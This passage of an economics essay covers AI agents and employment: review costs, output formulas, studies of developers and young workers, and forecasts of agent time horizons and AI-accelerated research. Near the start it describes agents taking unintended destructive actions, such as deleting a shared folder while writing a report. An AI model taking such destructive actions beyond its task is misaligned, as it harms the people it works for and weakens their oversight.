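An employer could save the two hours of review by using the agent's work unchecked. Let L be the total loss from a bad result that nobody catches, measured in hours of work. Without review, the average loss per task is (1 − p)L, so skipping it is worthwhile only if L is less than H + v/(1 − p). That limit is about 23 hours at an 85% success rate and 210 hours at 99%. An employer with the 99% agent could sensibly stop checking internal summaries, but probably not building plans, where one wrong measurement can cause a loss far greater than 210 hours.

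This calculation covers only bad results. In 2026, developers reported agents taking actions that nobody had intended, which can do harm even when the agent completes its task. For example, an agent might write an excellent report but delete a shared folder along the way. Suppose such an accident happens once in 1,000 tasks and does damage worth 5,000 hours of work. The average loss is then five hours per task, which is more than the review would have taken.

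Reading the finished report would not reveal the missing folder. Someone would have to read the record of the agent's actions or approve the risky ones beforehand, and both take time. The employer could instead limit what the agent can access, but then the agent can do less of the job.

The firm also may not pay for all the damage. If it bears a tenth of the loss and its customers bear the rest, its share averages only half an hour per task, so a two-hour check looks like a waste of money. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents without checks in this situation.

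### A whole job

Most jobs include some tasks that the worker can delegate and others that they can't. Suppose a worker successfully delegates a share a of their working time, and reviewing the results takes a fraction r of the time that those tasks used to take. The same work now needs 1 − a + ar of the original time, so output per worker rises by a factor of:

g = 1 / (1 − a + ar)

If a is 0.8 and r is 0.25, the worker spends 20% of the original time on tasks they can't delegate and another 20% on review. Output per worker rises by a factor of 2.5. Without review, it would rise by a factor of five.

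| Share of time delegated | Output factor with no review | Review takes 25% of the old time | Review takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Output can't rise by more than a factor of 1/r, however much the worker delegates. Someone who has already delegated 95% of a job therefore gains little by delegating the rest, and much more by finding a quicker way to check the delegated work.

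The figures in the table hold only if the agent succeeds at every task. Including the time spent redoing failed work makes r equal to v/H + 1 − p, where p is the success rate. For the ten-hour task with a success rate of 85%, r is 0.35, and delegating 80% of the job multiplies output by 2.1. With a success rate of 41%, output is multiplied by only 1.2.

A factor of 2.5 means that four people can do the work of ten. If the firm can pool the remaining work, the agent would replace six workers, even though it could not do any of the ten jobs alone. A firm with a single accountant can't pool the work this way, so it must keep paying a full salary for 40% of the work unless the accountant agrees to work part-time or the firm buys the service from outside.

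### What happened to programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

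AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected all developers in the same month. They estimated that AI use raised output by 46%. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so it could have come from better models or from something else. The company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on spending and a lot of new code. In parts of the code dating from before 2022, the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

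Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The company turned much of the reviewing over to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%.

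In terms of the formula, the company raised g partly by cutting r. The share of changes it had to reverse did not rise, which suggests that review costs can fall quickly where work is easy to check. But counting reversals is a crude measure of quality, because it would miss code that works today but becomes expensive to maintain next year.

The study was not about employment, but total output rose by a factor of 3.1 and output per active developer by 2.1, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half. Some of the additional developers may have been managers who had started writing code again, and the company may have been expanding anyway. Still, the company seems to have used AI to produce more software rather than the same amount with fewer people.

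Studies of other projects disagree about whether AI-written code takes longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments. Developers may be giving some agents easier tasks, which would speed up acceptance. He et al. found no extra rounds of review, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. These figures don't measure how many minutes a reviewer spends, which the delegation formula requires.

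Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens after programmers have written the code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similar user from a year earlier. The developers had access to three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. These are the combined effects of all three:

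| Measure of output | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

The gain is smaller for measures closer to finished software. Narayanan estimated that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If that third becomes 2.8 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole-job formula gives a rise in output of about 27%, close to the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, since the number of commits is a rough measure of how fast people write code.

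Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At zero, a stage would need the two in fixed proportions, and extra code would be useless without extra people to handle it. At 0.25, extra code helps a little. If code and human effort carry equal weight at a stage, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

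This elasticity applies to the tools of 2022 to early 2026 and could change. Demirer and colleagues expect the limit to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied had already started giving AI more of those later stages.

### From output per worker to jobs

Higher output per worker reduces employment only if customers don't buy enough of the extra output. Economists measure their response with the elasticity of demand, e. Roughly speaking, if the price falls by 1%, customers buy e% more. Suppose labour is the only cost and the price falls in line with it, to 1/g of its old level. Customers then buy gᵉ times as much, and since each worker produces g times as much, employment changes by a factor of:

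gᵉ / g = g^(e − 1)

| Output factor | Employment if e = 0.5 | If e = 1 | If e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −12% | no change | +14% |
| 2.5 | −37% | no change | +58% |
| 5 | −55% | no change | +124% |

Better agents make the effect larger in both directions. Tax returns are probably near the left of this table, because a household needs only one a year no matter how cheap it is. Custom software may be further to the right, since many small firms would like programs they can't afford today.

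The formula often overestimates employment. If wages are only 60% of a product's cost and the other costs stay the same, a factor of 2.5 lowers the price to 64% of what it was, instead of 40%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 22%. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, the price and sales don't change, and employment falls by 60%.

High demand also protects workers only while each extra unit needs some human time. As agents take over more of the job and review gets quicker, g rises without limit. If e is above one, the formula then predicts ever more jobs, which is wrong because the price can't fall below the cost of running the agents. The company in the study by He and colleagues spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. Once computing makes up most of the price, the human time per unit can keep falling without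 giving customers much reason to buy more. An occupation could therefore grow for years as agents improve, then shrink.

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share of the new apps attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Either way, the results give little support to the hope that demand will quickly absorb more consumer software. The data exclude software that companies buy or write for themselves, which may matter more for programmers' jobs.

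Employment also takes time to adjust. If a firm needs 37% fewer people and 10% of its staff leave each year, it can reach the new level in four to five years by not hiring, without dismissing anyone. In that case, job seekers would notice first.

### Employment in exposed occupations

Employment of young workers in the United States has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. As in the 2025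 version of the study, the declines were mainly in occupations where AI use mostly automates work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% on average. A cut in hiring would produce much the same pattern, with a small difference overall and a large one, like the 19% gap, among the young. Suppose everyone enters an occupation at 22 and stays for 40 years. If firms permanently cut their hiring of new entrants by a quarter, after four years the group aged 22 to 25 is a quarter smaller, while the whole workforce is only 2.5% smaller. The numbers for young workers could therefore be an early sign of a larger decline. They could also mean that AI replaces what beginners do but not what their senior colleagues do, as Brynjolfsson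 and colleagues suggest, because beginners rely more on knowledge that is already written down.

The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. It also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

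Researchers at the regional US Federal Reserve banks agree that layoffs are not the main reason, but disagree about what is. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people in them were taking longer to find new jobs. In January, the Dallas Fed had attributed young workers' losses mainly to fewer people going straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from university, and not to slower job finding among the unemployed. The two findings may be compatible. Graduates who go straight into a first job never count as unemployed, so a fall in their hiring need not change how long unemployed people take to find work.

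AI does not seem to explain most of the recent weakness in the American job market. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) examines why people were leaving unemployment more slowly in March 2026 than in July 2023. The slowdown was greatest among people with a strong record of employment in AI-exposed occupations, but they are a small part of the unemployed and accounted for at most about a third of the slowdown. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half. The exposure scores come from a 2020 paper that predates ChatGPT, so some occupations may be in the wrong group.

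### The dispute over causes

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is a flawed explanation for young workers' losses. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, they found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and software companies, which employ many exposed workers, had been expanding fast.

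Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. These are good answers to the claim that interest rates explain everything, but the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations were also already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. They describe their results as facts about employment, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

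Studies of new graduates have also found different effects. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, gave each college major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates usually took before the new AI tools spread. The version published by the US Census Bureau in September reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points among the most exposed graduates and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying industries.

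In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among all recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

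These results can both be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less. An average over all graduates can also hide losses in a few exposed majors, especially in a national survey that includes few people of that age. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a general crisis for graduates but weak evidence about the most exposed ones. Studies of the whole workforce can miss concentrated losses in the same way. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

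Even if AI did cause the fall in hiring, agents may not be doing the missing workers' jobs. In the survey of executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, ten times as many had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI as had made them because of AI already in use. Firms could hold back on hiring for the same reason, in which case the employment figures would partly reflect what managers expect of agents. If agents have taken over the beginners' work, a firm should produce as much as before without its remaining staff working longer hours. But if managers only expect agents to take over that work soon, it should pile up, and the firm will have to start hiring again unless the agents improve in time.

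## When could agents take over most intellectual work?

Managers who hire less because they expect better agents are relying on a forecast. Such forecasts can refer to three events: AI systems taking over the research that improves AI, AI systems matching the best human experts at most tasks done on a computer, or employers replacing most of the people who do those tasks. A company might automate AI research without matching experts in other fields, because much of that research is programming that tests can check. Expert-level systems might also exist for years before most employers reorganise around them.

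### From a doubling time to a date

The simplest forecasts extend METR's trend in time horizons. The wait for the horizon to grow from h to H hours is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(H/h), the number of doublings needed. In results published in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon at roughly 40 hours. A month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is about 2.1 doublings away, and a year (about 2,000 hours) is about 5.6. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then in about seven months agents will have even odds of completing month-long tasks, and in about 20 months they will have even odds on year-long tasks. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the waits are about 14 and 40 months.

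A month is a natural milestone because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* observes, most jobs don't require planning or carrying out work over a longer period. An agent that could do whatever a person does remotely in a month could automate much of the economy. But the essay warns that METR's first results don't predict this, since they came from software, reasoning and similar tasks where models are especially strong.

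Most employers will want agents to succeed more than half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% reliability adds 1.6 doublings. Naam found a 33-fold gap between estimates for METR's tasks and the horizon inside OpenAI. Closing that gap takes about five more doublings, which is 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

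| Milestone | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | end of 2027 | early 2029 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success, 33-fold gap | mid-2029 | end of 2031 |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success, 33-fold gap | mid-2030 | early 2034 |

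These dates concern only task length. They don't include the time agents might need to acquire good judgment or learn a particular job, or that firms might need to reorganise. The same is true of the coherence essay's projection that agents would be able to do almost all remote tasks by 2030.

Even as forecasts of task length, the dates for 80% success may be too early. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, a ratio of ten instead of three. If that ratio persisted, those dates would be another six months later at the faster rate and another year later at the slower one.

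The forecast date depends as much on the starting horizon as on the doubling rate. In early 2026, one analysis of the economics of AI agents estimated that agents would not have even odds of completing month-long plans until about January 2029. It started from a horizon of about five hours and assumed a doubling every seven months. Reaching a work month of 160 hours, which is 32 times as long, would take five doublings, or 35 months. By November the horizon had doubled three times. The same method now gives early 2028, or mid-2027 at the faster rate, so less than a year of new data moved the date 11 to 18 months earlier.

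Growth could also slow. The same analysis put the chance of a marked slowdown in AI investment by the end of 2027 at 40–50%, and gave a doubling time of 14 months as one possible result. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, agents would then have even odds of completing month-long tasks in spring 2029. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, predicted that the tenfold yearly growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can multiply a small share by moving money from elsewhere, but once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's November results did not yet show this slowdown.

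### How long a horizon would be enough?

Nobody knows what horizon agents would need to replace human programmers, let alone office workers in general. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At the current doubling time he assumed, four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

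If the horizon doubled steadily every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026, it would reach one year in about September 2029. The mid-2028 forecast therefore relied on growth speeding up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had huge weaknesses. They were unsure whether any finite horizon corresponded to fully automated programming, and they noted that people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers.

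Ajeya Cotra doubts that time horizons stay meaningful beyond a few weeks of work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she points out that an hour of debugging is hard to split among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is fairly easy to split, and people nearly always split projects that would take one person years. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on software of any size. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't see the whole project might take two months. If it works even partly, the table's dates for year-long tasks are too late for many software projects.

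### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The dates in the table assume a steady rate of growth, but agents that help build better agents could speed it up. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

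The published evidence centres on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Another is that Anthropic trains its models less for benchmarks than its competitors do.

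METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This suggests that agents are improving even where instructions are vague, though only within programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

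Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She divides progress into two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so better algorithms must have supplied the whole increase. If they used to supply a share s of progress, they must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for total progress to double. That is three times as fast if s is one half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds.

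Researchers find better algorithms by working and by running experiments, which also need computing. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, output rises with the square root of each:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra experimental computing requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of that factor. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of this speed-up for late 2026 is tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

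Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experimental compute. This considerably weakens Cotra's conclusion. In the formula above, doubling experimental compute halves the labour required, so a speed-up of 2 to 4.5 times would be enough.

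He also finds the poll results implausible. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the answers leave out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, asking people what they would sacrifice is probably more reliable than taking emoji votes on how much faster they feel. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

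Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment.

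In late November, though, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He may have been referring to the two stronger models that Google released after Gemini 4 Argon, so his remark need not contradict the October report. Still, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the measurements in that report. Tadepalli notes that Google nearly caught up with its competitors with those two models although its internal models had seemed weaker, which would be surprising if help from internal models largely determined who was ahead.

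Faster progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback from better AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of this feedback, each improvement causes a further improvement k times as large. If k is 0.2, an initial gain of 10% eventually grows to 12.5%. If k is above one, gains keep growing until something else limits them. Naam wrote in September and based his argument partly on a lack of visible acceleration. METR's November findings weaken that part of his argument, but they don't show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

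### Forecasts from November 2026

METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. The most detailed revision is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts two events. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

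In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. All of them now think that it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that the second kind of AI will arrive before 2028. They take METR's findings to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is what 80% of an extra 0.9 comes to. Several calculations then lead to dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

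| What they extrapolate | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-ups that researchers report for themselves | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

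Several of these dates were calculated with data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If the company's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its index exaggerates recent progress, several of the dates will be too early. The earliest date deserves the least weight. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Restricting a model to very unlikely runs can give strange results if the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had failed, but reached no strong conclusions.

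Other forecasters were more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In December 2025, Patel had expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

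Much of the disagreement concerns the step from automating AI research to matching experts in every field. Mowshowitz expects this step to be quick, because automated researchers could build better AI systems, which would then master the remaining fields. Tadepalli replies that METR studied only AI research, so its findings give no reason to expect this step to be quick. Progress in other fields may require data that AI companies don't have, especially where good work is hard to define.

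Human learning supports Mowshowitz's side, since people acquire decent judgment from far fewer results than current training needs. An automated researcher might discover how to train AI systems that learn as efficiently. But it would still need some results from the field in question, and computer-based research can't shorten the wait for results such as the outcome of a year-long client contract. Late-2026 models performed poorly on judgment tasks, which suggests that this step is still ahead but doesn't show how long it will take once research speeds up.

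### How earlier forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

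AI's test scores and revenue are only loosely related to how many workers it replaces. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2025 could easily overestimate how many accountants it will have replaced by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would replace radiologists, even though it did become good at reading scans.

Cotra's forecasts for METR's horizon show that correcting for past errors is also difficult. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. November's figure of roughly 40 hours is well above her January median but well below her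 March guess, and at the current doubling time it would grow to only about 52 hours by the end of December. On present evidence, her January forecast was closer than her March guess, but this is provisional because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the November figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Ryan Greenblatt has also both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far*, he recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt then expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the roughly twofold speed-up in METR's assessment.

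The *AI 2027* scenario seems to underestimate how much AI speeds up research and greatly overestimate how long a task agents can complete reliably. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. If both figures are right, agents can speed up research a great deal but still can't finish most long assignments alone. Researchers may gain mainly from handing over many short tasks, in which case a company's pace of progress would be a poor guide to how many of its employees agents could replace.

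Cole Wyeth, who researches the mathematical theory of ideal agents, suspected in 2025 that much of the recent progress was an illusion caused by training models for benchmarks. He expected this to show up in METR's measurements before horizons reached eight hours. He later conceded that he had underestimated reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but still considered sequential decision-making, as in Pokémon, by far the biggest weakness of language models. He said the weakness might be temporary, caused by poor perception or by what companies chose to train.

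In 2026 he conceded a bet on AI progress. For a couple of months he had expected to lose, but Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon still surprised him. He now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though he gave much longer ones a substantial chance. He said METR's measurements were not his main reason for changing his mind.

Wyeth seems to have correctly identified where models were weakest but misjudged how long this would hold them back. The Slay the Spire results fit that reading, since the best models improved very quickly at the base difficulty but still lost most runs at the hardest setting. A forecaster who identifies a real weakness still has to estimate how fast it is shrinking, and much of the recent error has come from that estimate.

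### From capable systems to replaced workers

None of these forecasts gives a date by which employers will have replaced most intellectual workers. Lifland and colleagues, for example, describe AI that would be capable of automating all white-collar work, but employers would still have to decide to use it that way.

If such a system became available at the end of 2027 and every firm then stopped replacing people who left, half of the original jobs would still exist in mid-2034 if 10% of the remaining staff left each year, or in early 2031 if 20% did. Firms could cut jobs much faster by dismissing people, and new competitors could start with hardly any staff. Job cuts would be slower where the law requires a human decision or where lower prices brought in many more customers.

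Some replacement could also happen before AI matches the best experts, because employers compare an agent with the person who would otherwise do the work, and that person is rarely among the world's best. Customer support centres and translation agencies could therefore shrink while agents are still poor at choosing research projects.
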